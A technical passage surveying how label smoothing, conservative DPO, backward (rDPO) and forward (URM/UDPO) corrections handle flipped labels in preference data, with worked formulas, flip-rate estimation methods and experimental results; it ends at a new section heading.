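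Label smoothing limits the harm from a memorised error. Suppose the true gap in score between two texts is 4, but their only recorded label is wrong. Ordinary training can push the learned gap to −10 or lower, and some of the error may carry over to the scores of similar texts. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the gap stops at −2.20. The same limit applies to correct labels, so clear and slight preferences both end at 2.20 when memorised.

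In DPO the limit is loose. At β = 0.1, a gap of 2.20 in the implicit reward allows training to multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e²², or about 3.6 billion. The ratio stays finite, but the policy can still almost eliminate the rejected response.

The benefit of label smoothing depends on the amount of data. Suppose the true gap between two outputs is 2, so people choose the better one 88% of the time, and ten people judge the pair without making careless mistakes. All ten agree in 28% of such samples, and ordinary training then has no finite estimate of the gap. With a smoothing rate of 0.05, the estimate is 2.94 after a unanimous vote, 1.82 after a nine-to-one vote, and 1.87 on average over all possible votes, which is close to the true gap. With unlimited judgements, the smoothed estimate settles at 1.68, whereas ordinary training would reach 2.

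Huang and colleagues study this trade-off for a single training step. A step based on one label has the right direction on average but varies a lot with the label. Smoothing reduces this variation but introduces a bias. At a rate of one half, the step is the same whichever output the annotator chose. If p is the share of people who choose the first output, the rate that minimises the squared error of the step is 2p(1 − p). This rate is 0.21 when p is 88%, and zero when everyone agrees.

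They acknowledge that the result is difficult to extend to larger batches. If the batch consists of n labels for the same pair, the extension is simple, because averaging reduces the variation but not the bias. The best rate becomes

2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − 2p)² + 4p(1 − p)).

At p = 88%, this is 0.21 for one label, 0.034 for ten and 0.004 for a hundred. The formula has no term for the flip rate. If some labels are flipped, p is the recorded share, including the flips. The theorem therefore supports smoothing as a way to steady training, but not as a way to remove errors.

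Smoothing can increase the relative influence of labels that look wrong. Without smoothing, when the model's gap is 2, a label that agrees with it pushes with a strength of 0.12, and one that contradicts it pushes back with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as hard. A smoothing rate of 0.1 lowers these strengths to 0.02 and 0.78, so the contradicting label pushes about 41 times as hard.

Research on image classification reached a similar position. In *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) found smoothing competitive with methods that correct the loss for noise, despite the objection that it amounts to injecting more symmetric noise. They attribute much of this to regularisation, similar to shrinking the model's weights. Wei and colleagues later found that the advantage disappeared at high noise rates, where their theory favours negative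 smoothing. Both findings make sense if smoothing prevents overfitting but introduces a bias. When labels are very noisy, the fitted probabilities are already too close to one half, and smoothing moves them closer still.

### Three tests on comparisons

The three direct tests of smoothing on comparisons gave different results, but they also tested rather different things.

Lee and colleagues tested the situation closest to the one conservative DPO is supposed to address. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a smoothing rate of 0.05, using 500 comparisons from their mistake teacher, which has a 10% flip rate. Over five runs, they judged the gains "marginal", and in the main text they call smoothing "not effective" against corrupted labels. This test covered only one task, one learning algorithm and one smoothing rate. Their reward model also had other protection against extreme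 scores, since it averaged three networks and kept the score for each time step between −1 and 1. The limit on scores was weak, because the totals for two 50-step clips could still differ by 100, but the averaging may have left less overfitting for smoothing to prevent.

Wang, Gan and colleagues report the most favourable result for uniform smoothing. Their reward model, GRAM, is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B". They first trained it to generate pairs of responses without any preference labels, and then trained it on 400,000 labelled comparisons with a smoothing rate of 0.1. They call smoothing "critical", but the measured gains for the version with three billion parameters are modest:

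| Model with 3 billion parameters | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM without smoothing | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| GRAM, standard smoothing | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| GRAM, smoothing over the two answers only | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| Plain generative model without smoothing | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Plain generative model, standard smoothing | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Plain generative model, smoothing over the two answers only | 66.7% | 80.2% |

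RewardBench is a public test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The first test set has 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The consistent direction of the differences is more persuasive than any single difference. Standard smoothing presumably spreads the target over the language model's whole vocabulary, so almost none of it reaches the opposite answer. If so, the gain came mainly from the version that penalises the gap.

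The best smoothing rate depended on the test. For the eight-billion-parameter GRAM, accuracy on data like the training set peaked at 71.9% with a rate of 0.01, while accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 85.1% with a rate of 0.1. Higher rates hurt both. Wang, Gan and colleagues chose 0.1 partly because of the RewardBench results, so 85.1% is probably a slight overestimate. On a third benchmark, standard smoothing lowered the plain eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.3% to 79.5%.

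GRAM's training data had no added errors, and accuracy measures only whether the model ranks responses in the right order. One would expect a regulariser to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the improvement does not show whether the gaps between scores moved closer to the true ones.

Smoothing the plain generative model also helped after reinforcement learning, raising the trained policy's win rate from 6.8% to 8.8% in an AlpacaEval comparison judged by GPT-4. GRAM's scoring rule may explain part of this gain. It uses the probability that a response beats a reference response as the reward, and probabilities bunch together near 1. If two responses have gaps of 4 and 6 over the reference, their rewards are 0.982 and 0.998, a difference of 0.016. If smoothing halved both gaps, the rewards would be 0.881 and 0.953, a difference of 0.072. Shrinking the gaps can therefore increase the differences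 between rewards when the reward is a probability, but not when it is an ordinary score.

In the third test, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) smoothed only certain groups of pairs. For *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, they trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and measured preference strength by the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. For the 10% of pairs with the lowest strength, where they believed most labels were wrong, smoothing made accuracy rise faster and stay stable, whereas accuracy under ordinary training later declined.

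It is unclear whether those runs used smoothing in the usual sense. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report settings of 0.05 and 0.2 for the weakest pairs and 0.8 for the strongest. In their first formula the setting is the weight on the opposite answer, but in a later one it is the weight on the recorded answer. A setting of 0.8 makes sense only in the later formula, because in the first it would train the model to reverse the clearest labels. If the later formula also applies to the weakest pairs, settings of 0.05 and 0.2 put most of the weight on the opposite answer. The improvement would then come from finding wrong labels and reversing them.

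The result for the strongest 10% is easier to interpret. When the reward model was trained on these pairs alone, its training loss quickly fell towards zero while its validation loss rose. Smoothing slowed the fall in training loss and improved performance. These pairs probably contained few wrong labels, so this is good evidence that smoothing prevents overfitting to easy examples. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the same group's longer report, says that smoothing had almost no effect on close pairs. It also says that smoothing can be used against errors "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data". Uniform smoothing does not meet this condition, because it treats every pair the same way.

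The test with known random flips found little benefit, and the clearest benefits came on data without added flips or on pairs whose labels were probably right. This fits the regularisation account better than the idea that smoothing repairs errors. But the tests differ in model size, amount of data, type of reward and measure of success, and none varied the flip rate and the amount of data together. If smoothing repairs random flips, its benefit should grow with the flip rate even when data are plentiful, whereas a purely regularising effect should shrink as the number of labels per pair increases.

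### Soft labels that depend on the pair

A soft label is any training target between 0 and 1. Uniform smoothing produces only two such values, one for each recorded answer, so the smoothed label contains the same information as the original. Other soft labels vary from pair to pair and can contain information that the recorded answer does not.

The correct soft label depends on how clear the preference is, as well as on the flip rate. Suppose a pair of outputs has a true gap of 4, so that 98.2% of people prefer the first, and 20% of labels are flipped at random. Conservative DPO with s = 0.2 uses a target of 0.8 when the label favours the first output and 0.2 when it favours the second. These targets are right if nothing else is known about the pair. For a pair this clear, however, Bayes' rule gives a 99.5% probability that the annotator meant the first output when the label favours the first,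 and 93.2% when it favours the second. Weighted by how often each label occurs, these two probabilities average 98.2%, the true share of people who prefer the first output. Soft labels can therefore undo random flips completely, but only if the developer knows the flip rate and already has a good estimate of the preference.

Vote shares are the simplest informative soft labels. If seven of ten annotators choose the first output, a target of 0.7 gives a gap of 0.85, the same as training on all ten labels separately. Taking the majority vote and smoothing it at 0.1 gives a gap of 2.20 for both this pair and a unanimous one. Vote shares preserve the difference between a slight preference and a strong one, although flips affect them in the same way as individual labels.

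Wang, Zheng and colleagues use their ten reward models for the same purpose when there is only one vote. They convert the average gap into a probability with the logistic function and train a new reward model on this soft label. In one example, the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. The average gap was −5.86, which gives a soft label of 0.003, so training in effect reverses the annotator's preference. The soft label is 0.50 for two almost interchangeable replies to a request for a running routine, and 0.9999 for a comparison in which the annotator preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address to a reply that supplied one.

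With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a policy trained on this reward beat one trained with ordinary RLHF on 69 of 100 harmful prompts and lost on 7. On prompts that tested helpfulness, it won 24 and lost 16. Just flipping the labels with the lowest preference strength gave almost the same result on harmful prompts, with 66 wins and 10 losses. Most of the improvement on harmful prompts therefore seems to come from finding wrong labels, and little from grading the remaining ones.

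These soft labels pool evidence from similar pairs, so the models' predictions can outweigh an isolated error. The soft labels cannot restore gaps that random flips have narrowed, because the ten models learn from flipped labels too. Systematic bias is worse, because all ten models will learn it and the soft labels will reproduce it with high confidence.

Huang and colleagues instead vary the smoothing rate during training. Their method, confidence-aware label smoothing, groups pairs by the model's current predicted probability and sets each group's smoothing rate to the fraction of its labels that disagree with the model's prediction. On two language models, with 7 and 15 billion parameters, the method had a higher win rate than DPO with a fixed smoothing rate, as judged by both GPT-4 and a separate reward model.

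They also show that their method does not recover the true probabilities, even with unlimited clean data. Their formula for the fitted probability simplifies, for a positive true gap Δ, to a fitted gap of

log cosh(Δ) = log((e^Δ + e^(−Δ)) / 2).

Smoothing labels in proportion to their disagreement reduces true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 to 0.43, 1.33 and 3.31, and a gap of 0.1 to 0.005. Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, which is the reverse of the flattening that uniform flips produce. The labels on a close pair already disagree, so smoothing them for that disagreement counts the same uncertainty twice. The method also doesn't undo flips. With a flip rate of 20%, true gaps of 2 and 4 end at 0.42 and 0.70, lower than with uniform smoothing at 0.1.

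Their simulations with logistic regression suggest that smoothing would help more with better information about the choice probabilities. They set each smoothing rate from the true choice probability, p, which a developer would not know. With few examples relative to the number of parameters, such as 1,000 examples for 500 parameters, setting the rate to the smaller of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing.

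Soft labels can also set how much a pair counts without setting a target for its gap. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) averages the two responses' likelihoods geometrically, using the soft label as the weight. For DPO, this multiplies the gap by 2p̂ − 1 before it enters the logistic loss, where p̂ is the soft label for the preferred response. A label of 0.5 removes the pair's effect on training, 0.75 halves the gap, and 1 gives the ordinary loss. With a label of 0.75, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas a vote share of 0.75 used as a target would put the minimum loss at a finite gap. The method therefore reduces the influence of doubtful pairs but does not train the model to match the choice probabilities.

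*DPO-PRO* (2025) also treats doubtful pairs differently from clear ones. It trains the policy to do well under unfavourable assumptions about the preference probabilities, which is equivalent to DPO with a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. Uniform smoothing applies the same rate to near-ties and unanimous choices, and it distorts the gap most for the unanimous ones.

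## Modelling the flip rate and correcting for it

When two outputs have a true reward gap of 2, people choose the worse one 12% of the time. If 20% of labels are then flipped at random, 27% of the labels favour the worse output. A developer who knows the flip rate can work back from 27% to 12%, and can build that calculation into training by changing either the loss or the model's prediction. With enough labels and the right flip rate, both methods recover the sizes of the reward gaps, which ordinary label smoothing cannot do. But developers can seldom determine the flip rate from the labels alone, and setting it too high exaggerates people's preferences.

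### The transition matrix

Both corrections come from work on classification. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe the errors with a transition matrix, T, which lists the probability that each intended label turns into each recorded one. A comparison has only two labels, so the matrix has four entries:

| Intended label | Record favours the first output | Record favours the second output |
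|---|---|---|
| First output is better | 1 − ε₁ | ε₁ |
| Second output is better | ε₂ | 1 − ε₂ |

Under uniform flip noise, ε₁ and ε₂ both equal ε. Applying the matrix to the intended probabilities gives the recorded share from earlier, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ). The inverse matrix, which exists unless ε is one half, converts recorded shares back into intended ones. Its entries are (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) on the diagonal and −ε/(1 − 2ε) elsewhere. The negative entries can serve as weights in a loss, although they cannot be probabilities.

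### Correcting the loss

Backward correction applies the inverse matrix to the loss. Write ℓ(Δ) for the logistic loss on a label that favours the first output. The corrected loss for that label is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) − ε · ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues use this formula with DPO's implicit reward and call the method robust DPO, or rDPO. They also apply the formula to explicit reward models.

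Suppose the annotator meant to choose the first output and the flip rate is 20%. In 80% of cases the recorded label is correct and the corrected loss is 4/3 · ℓ(Δ) − 1/3 · ℓ(−Δ). In the other 20% the label is flipped and the corrected loss is 4/3 · ℓ(−Δ) − 1/3 · ℓ(Δ). The terms in ℓ(−Δ) cancel in the average, leaving ℓ(Δ), the loss on the intended label. This holds at every value of Δ, so the average training step is the same as with clean labels.

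The formula is the negative label smoothing described earlier. For the logistic loss, ℓ(−Δ) equals ℓ(Δ) + Δ, so the corrected loss simplifies to

ℓ(Δ) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · Δ.

Ordinary smoothing adds a penalty for gaps in the direction of the label, whereas backward correction adds a bonus for them. The bonus has no upper limit, so a network that can fit every training label can make the corrected loss arbitrarily negative by widening the gaps.

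### Correcting the prediction

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. The reward model predicts what the annotator intended, the transition matrix turns this into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares that with the record:

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)].

Christiano and colleagues already did this in 2017, since their 10% chance of a random answer amounts to setting ε = 0.05. This caps the loss on any label at −log(0.05), about 3.0, while the ordinary loss on a contradicted label grows without limit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and estimates the chance of a random answer from the data instead.

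Chowdhury and colleagues reject the forward loss because it is biased: its average over flips does not equal the clean loss. But Patrini and colleagues prove that, for the logistic loss and others that recover probabilities, the forward loss on noisy labels has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean ones. This property is weaker than unbiasedness, but it is enough here because it keeps the bias in the loss values from carrying over to the reward gaps.

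Conservative DPO approximates the forward loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes the forward loss as the exact likelihood under a known flip rate, conservative DPO as an upper bound on it, and rDPO as an unbiased correction. The bound arises because smoothing averages two logarithms, whereas forward correction takes the logarithm of an average. Minimising an upper bound can give a different solution from minimising the loss itself, which is why smoothing shrinks gaps that the forward loss recovers.

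Wang and colleagues, whose *Unbiased Alignment* contains the inverse formula for flattened gaps, reach forward correction by another route. They substitute that formula into the ordinary loss and obtain the unbiased reward model (URM) loss,

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

The version for DPO's implicit reward is UDPO. To see that this is forward correction, write both logistic functions in the mixture over the same denominator:

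(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ) = [(1 − ε) · e^Δ + ε] / (e^Δ + 1) = (1 − ε) · (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1).

Taking −log of both sides gives the URM loss plus −log(1 − ε). Wang and colleagues drop this constant because it does not affect training at a fixed a. But if a developer chooses a by comparing validation losses, dropping the constant biases the comparison towards high flip rates, because a larger a then gives a lower loss on the same predictions.

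### The same solution by different routes

If a share q of the recorded labels for a pair favour the first output, both corrections are lowest where

σ(Δ) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With unlimited data and a flexible model, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. During training, they differ in how strongly each label pushes the gap. The table shows the push towards the recorded answer when ε and the smoothing rate are both 0.2. A negative gap means the model's prediction contradicts the label.

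| Current gap in favour of the label | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Backward (rDPO) | Forward (URM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.001 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Backward correction adds the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), to every push. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this makes rDPO move faster than DPO in the wrong direction whenever a label is flipped. They rely on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones, which works if the network has to treat similar pairs alike. If the network memorises each pair separately, correct labels on other pairs can't offset a flipped one, and backward correction pushes the gap towards the recorded answer harder than ordinary training does.

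Under forward correction, a label has almost no effect once the model strongly predicts the opposite. At ε = 0.2, the push from a label is strongest at a gap of −0.69, where it reaches one third, and it fades on either side. A flipped label therefore does little harm if the model has already learned the general pattern. But correct labels lose their effect in the same way, so forward correction depends more on a good start than the ordinary loss does. If the model has wrongly learned a gap of −4, each correct label gives a push of only 0.05, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary loss.

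For any given gap, the two corrections give a contradicting label the same weight relative to an agreeing one. When the model scores the first output 2 higher than the second, a contradicting label counts 2.7 times as much as an agreeing one under both corrections (1.21 to 0.45 for backward correction). The pushes from the two kinds of label must balance when the gap is right, and at a true gap of 2 there are 2.7 agreeing labels for every contradicting one. Under the ordinary loss the ratio of weights is about seven, so the gap shrinks.

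Small samples are a problem for both the forward and backward corrections. Suppose ten people label a pair with a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of 20%. If eight or more choose the same output, the recorded share is at least 1 − ε, or 80%, and neither correction has a finite solution. This happens in 46% of such samples. Ordinary training has no finite solution only when all ten agree, which happens in 4%. The forward loss levels off as the estimated gap grows, but the backward loss keeps falling whenever the share is above 80%. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix if T's inverse is unstable, which for uniform flips is the same as assuming a lower flip rate.

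### What the correction costs in labels

A correction cannot restore the information that the flips destroyed, so it needs more labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the rDPO policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's. They assume a policy that is linear in fixed features apart from the final normalisation, and training data that cover those features well. Under these conditions, rDPO needs about

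1/(1 − 2ε)²

times as many flipped labels as DPO needs clean ones for the same guarantee. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

This is a ratio of two upper bounds, and it is exact only for close pairs. For clear pairs, measuring the gap takes more labels than the ratio implies. The next table shows how many times more noisy labels than clean ones it takes to estimate a single pair's gap with the same precision, when the number of labels is large.

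| Flip rate | Near-tie | True gap of 2 | True gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 26 |
| 40% | 25 | 58 | 341 |

When annotators make no errors, the rare choices of the worse option distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 3. At a flip rate of 20%, those choices are hidden among a much larger number of errors. Forward and backward correction remove the flattening on average, but their estimates of the largest gaps may be too noisy to use.

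### Different flip rates for the two labels

The two rows of the transition matrix can have different flip rates. Showing the two answers in each pair in random order turns a bias towards one position into uniform noise. If an annotator reverses 5% of intended choices for the first answer but 25% of those for the second, random ordering gives every pair a flip rate of 15%. The developer needs only this one number, and both corrections work as before.

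The equivalence that Nishimori and colleagues prove extends this to labels that already exist. If a share π of the intended labels favour the first output, swapping half of the pairs at random and reversing their labels gives both rows the same average rate,

π · ε₁ + (1 − π) · ε₂.

In the illustration, 80% of the intended labels favour the first output. The annotator never reverses these labels but reverses half of the others, so the average flip rate is 10%. The average loss curve is the same before and after swapping.

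Shuffling does not remove a bias towards one model's answers, as the earlier GPT-4 example showed, and a uniform correction can make the bias worse. Suppose the annotator never reverses a choice for GPT-4's answer but reverses 40% of the choices for GPT-3's. If each model deserves to win half the time, the average flip rate is 20%. When two answers are equally good, 70% of the labels favour GPT-4's. Ordinary training then gives GPT-4's answer an undeserved lead of 0.85. A uniform correction at 20% raises that lead to 1.61, because it treats the biased majority as a real preference weakened by random flips.

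The full matrix can correct this if the developer records which model wrote each answer. With GPT-4's answer always listed first, the recorded share is ε₂ + (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)σ(Δ), or 0.4 + 0.6σ(Δ). A recorded share of 70% then gives a gap of zero, the correct value. So a developer should randomise the order before people see the pairs, but keep the record of which model wrote each answer. Xu and colleagues also let the flip rate vary with other features of the pair.

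### Setting the rate too high

Developers rarely know the flip rate, so they have to assume one. Wang and colleagues claim that overestimating it is harmless, because the URM loss still has the unbiased solution whenever the true flip rate is below the assumed one. They therefore advise assuming a rate high enough to cover any likely noise. When flip rates vary by pair, they recommend assuming a rate above the highest one.

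Their proof assumes that true preferences are certain, meaning that everyone would choose the same output if no labels were flipped. The right gap is then infinite. If 10% of the labels are flipped, assuming a rate of 10%, 20% or 40% gives an infinite gap in the right direction, so overestimating the rate does no harm in this case. Their simulation also uses a pair of this kind.

People's preferences are usually less certain. Suppose they split 70/30 and nobody makes a mistake. The right gap is then log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With an assumed flip rate of 0.2, the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.83, which is a gap of 1.61. At 0.3 or above, the correction treats the whole 30% minority as errors, and the gap diverges. Wang and colleagues derive a formula to prove that the loss ranks pairs correctly, and it gives the same figures.

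The next table shows the fitted gaps with unlimited data when the actual flip rate is 10%:

| Assumed flip rate | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | True gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| 10% (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 15% | 1.18 | 2.67 | No finite value |
| 20% | 1.44 | No finite value | No finite value |

If the developer cares about the gaps, it is safer to guess the flip rate too low than too high. An assumed rate that is too low leaves some of the flattening in place but is still better than no correction. A rate that is too high stretches the gaps, especially the largest, and soon gives moderate and overwhelming preferences the same infinite gap. In practice, regularisation or the end of training stops these gaps from growing, but their final size then depends more on those settings than on what people prefer.

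Overestimating the flip rate never reverses a single pair while the assumed rate is below one half, but, like flattening, it can reverse an order through a chain of comparisons. Suppose the labels are clean and the developer assumes a flip rate of 10%. Output a is truly 2 better than c, and the fitted gap is 3.71. Output b is 1.1 better than d, which is 1 better than c. Those fitted gaps are 1.47 and 1.32, which put b 2.79 above c. The model therefore ranks a above b, although b is better by 0.1.

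Wang and colleagues say that rDPO lacks URM's tolerance of a high assumed flip rate. When the assumed rate is too high, rDPO's loss has no lower bound and its gradient never fades to zero, so training may well be less stable. The location of the solution does not explain a difference, because it is the same for both losses, and when preferences are certain, rDPO's gap also goes to infinity in the right direction.

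### Where a flip rate could come from

A developer cannot work out both the flip rate and the preference from a single recorded share. If 73% of labels favour the first output, the preference could be 73% with no flips, 79% with 10% flips, 88% with 20% flips, or unanimous with 27% flips. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the developer does not observe even the 73% directly.

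Patrini and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data include "perfect examples", pairs whose correct label is certain. The recorded share for such a pair would be exactly 1 − ε, so the most confident prediction of a model trained on the noisy labels would give the flip rate. The method also works only if the model predicts the recorded shares accurately. A network that has memorised its labels will predict some of them with near certainty, and the estimated flip rate will then be close to zero.

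Under the Bradley-Terry model, no pair with a finite gap is a perfect example, so the method overestimates the flip rate by counting the remaining minority choices as flips. With a true flip rate of 20%, it gives 21% if the largest gap in the data is 4, but 27% if the largest gap is 2. Overestimating is the harmful direction, and it would be worst in a dataset of close pairs, where treating minority choices as errors also distorts the result most.

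Repeated labels help if each item has one correct answer that all annotators are trying to report. A theorem in *InstanT* (2023) states that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's transition matrix. For a comparison, a label is informative unless the annotator's recorded answers are unrelated to the intended ones. The reason for three is easiest to see with three annotators who each have their own uniform error rate. If annotators i and j agree on a share A of pairs, then

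2A − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

The agreement rate between two annotators gives one equation for their two unknown error rates. Adding a third annotator gives three pairwise agreement rates, and so three equations for three unknowns. If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the only solution in which every annotator is right more often than not has error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) notes that the three-label result depends on the labels being informative, and derives a stricter requirement that doesn't assume this.

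Adding annotators still does not distinguish carelessness from a close choice, as the earlier example of agreement rates showed. The calculation above counts chance variation in the answers annotators meant to give as error, so the correction exaggerates the preference.

Trusted judgements can separate the flip rate from the true preference rate. Suppose careful annotators, working without time pressure, choose the first output 88% of the time, while the ordinary labels favour it 73% of the time. Solving the noise formula for the flip rate gives (0.88 − 0.73)/(2 × 0.88 − 1), or about 20%. Obvious pairs are the most efficient for this, because nearly every contrary label on them is a mistake. With 400 such checks and a flip rate of 20%, the standard error is two percentage points. The estimate applies to the rest of the data only if people make mistakes as often on ordinary pairs as on obvious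 ones.

Without trusted judgements, developers usually tune the flip rate. For a public dataset of human comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. That choice worked, but it doesn't estimate how often people mislabelled pairs, because accuracy depends only on the order of each pair and the held-out labels contain errors too. The forward loss offers a better criterion, provided the developer keeps the constant. The likelihood of the held-out labels should be highest at the rate that best predicts the recorded shares. This only works if the Bradley-Terry model is right, because the method can only distinguish flips from preferences by the shape of the curve.

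The corrections in this section need only the average flip rate, so they avoid the much harder problem of finding which labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues suppose that the developer knows the true gap Δ for a pair and considers a flip as likely as not beforehand. Even the best possible test for whether the pair's single label was flipped is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 12% at a gap of 2 and 2% at a gap of 4. They prove that identifying every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of around log n, or 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons.

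### Experiments with robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main test on film reviews from IMDb. A language model, GPT-2 large, continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and the aim was a positive continuation. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, labelled each one by its reward, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average rewards were:

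| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% flips | Smoothing, 40% flips | Backward correction, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Backward correction did best in both rows, and rDPO had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps. Smoothing improved results with a separate reward model but worsened them with DPO. The spread of the scores suggests that most reviews scored close to 0 or 1. Ordinary DPO's average of 0.88 and standard deviation of 0.32 are what we would expect if about one review in eight were negative.

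The test suits the method unusually well. The flips are uniform, Chowdhury and colleagues know the flip rate, and the true preferences are certain, so there are no real minority choices to exaggerate. By the formula for how many extra labels the flips require, 10,000 labels at a flip rate of 40% are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough to learn to write positively. The reward also does not show whether the gaps between implicit rewards were right. A policy that wrote only glowing reviews would score about 1 even if those gaps were far too large.

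They also trained on the human comparisons in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), without adding any flips. They measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the responses that people had preferred. For GPT-2 large, the improvement was 24.3% with rDPO, 22.2% with DPO and 18.3% with smoothing. For Llama-2-7B, it was 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%. Smoothing and rDPO both used a rate of 0.1. Smoothing shrinks the implicit gaps and rDPO widens them, so the same ranking could result if the policies simply benefited from moving further from the reference model. Ruling this out would require comparing the methods across values of β.

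Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true rate of the flips they had added, and found it no better than ordinary DPO on either of their two datasets. This weakens the case for rDPO, although they may have tested the wrong formula. The rDPO formula in their appendix has a plus sign where the correction has a minus, which would make it ordinary label smoothing multiplied by a constant. The plus sign may be a misprint, since their proofs use the right sign.

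### Experiments with forward correction

Wang and colleagues compared all four losses on HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped on top of whatever errors the data already contained. To test a reward model, they generated 20 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-5 then compared this response with the starting model's default output. For DPO and its variants, it compared the trained policy's response with the starting model's. These are the average win rates over both datasets and all three flip rates:

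| Loss | Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5% | 63.9% | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| Smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| Backward | 75.7% | 65.9% | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Forward | 79.4% | 70.1% | 85.9% | 79.4% |

Forward correction had the highest average in every column. Its lead over the ordinary reward model was largest with many flips. With Qwen on HH, the forward-corrected model's win rate was 67.6% without added flips and 58.2% with 40% flips, compared with 63.4% and 43.9% for the ordinary model. With Llama on HH, however, 40% flips lowered the forward-corrected model's win rate by 8.8 percentage points and the ordinary model's by 10.3, so the correction prevented little of the decline.

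They repeated the comparison without added flips on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 and not from people, using two models with 8 billion parameters:

| Loss | Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model, Qwen-3-8B | DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 54.3% | 65.4% | 56.3% |
| Smoothing | 66.5% | 52.9% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| Backward | 63.6% | 63.9% | 72.1% | 58.3% |
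| Forward | 72.5% | 64.6% | 74.3% | 60.6% |

Smoothing lowered the win rate in all four columns. Backward correction raised Qwen's reward-model result by almost ten points but lowered Llama's by five.

Forward and backward correction have the same solution when data are unlimited, so the differences between them must come from training on limited data. The most likely reason the forward loss does better is that its gradient shrinks towards zero on labels the model strongly contradicts, whereas the backward loss's gradient is largest there. Patrini and colleagues also found that forward correction did better than backward in experiments on images and text that used the same transition matrix for both.

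Some of the gains probably have little to do with flips. On TL;DR with no added flips, Llama's win rate was 72.2% with DPO, 86.3% with UDPO and 86.5% with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses the squared loss and doesn't correct for a flip rate. UDPO and IPO both weaken the incentive to keep widening the implicit gap, so they may have prevented overfitting unrelated to wrong labels.

The reward-model tests also measure only order, since picking the best of 20 responses does not depend on how large the gaps are. That may be why high values of a worked well in practice. Wang and colleagues tried a version of UDPO rescaled to keep its largest push at 1, and on HH it did best with larger values of a at all three flip rates. They take this as support for their claim that overestimating is harmless. Win rates could support that claim for the order of the outputs, but they would not show whether the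 model had turned a 70/30 preference into a near-certainty.

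## Noise that depends on the pair or the annotator

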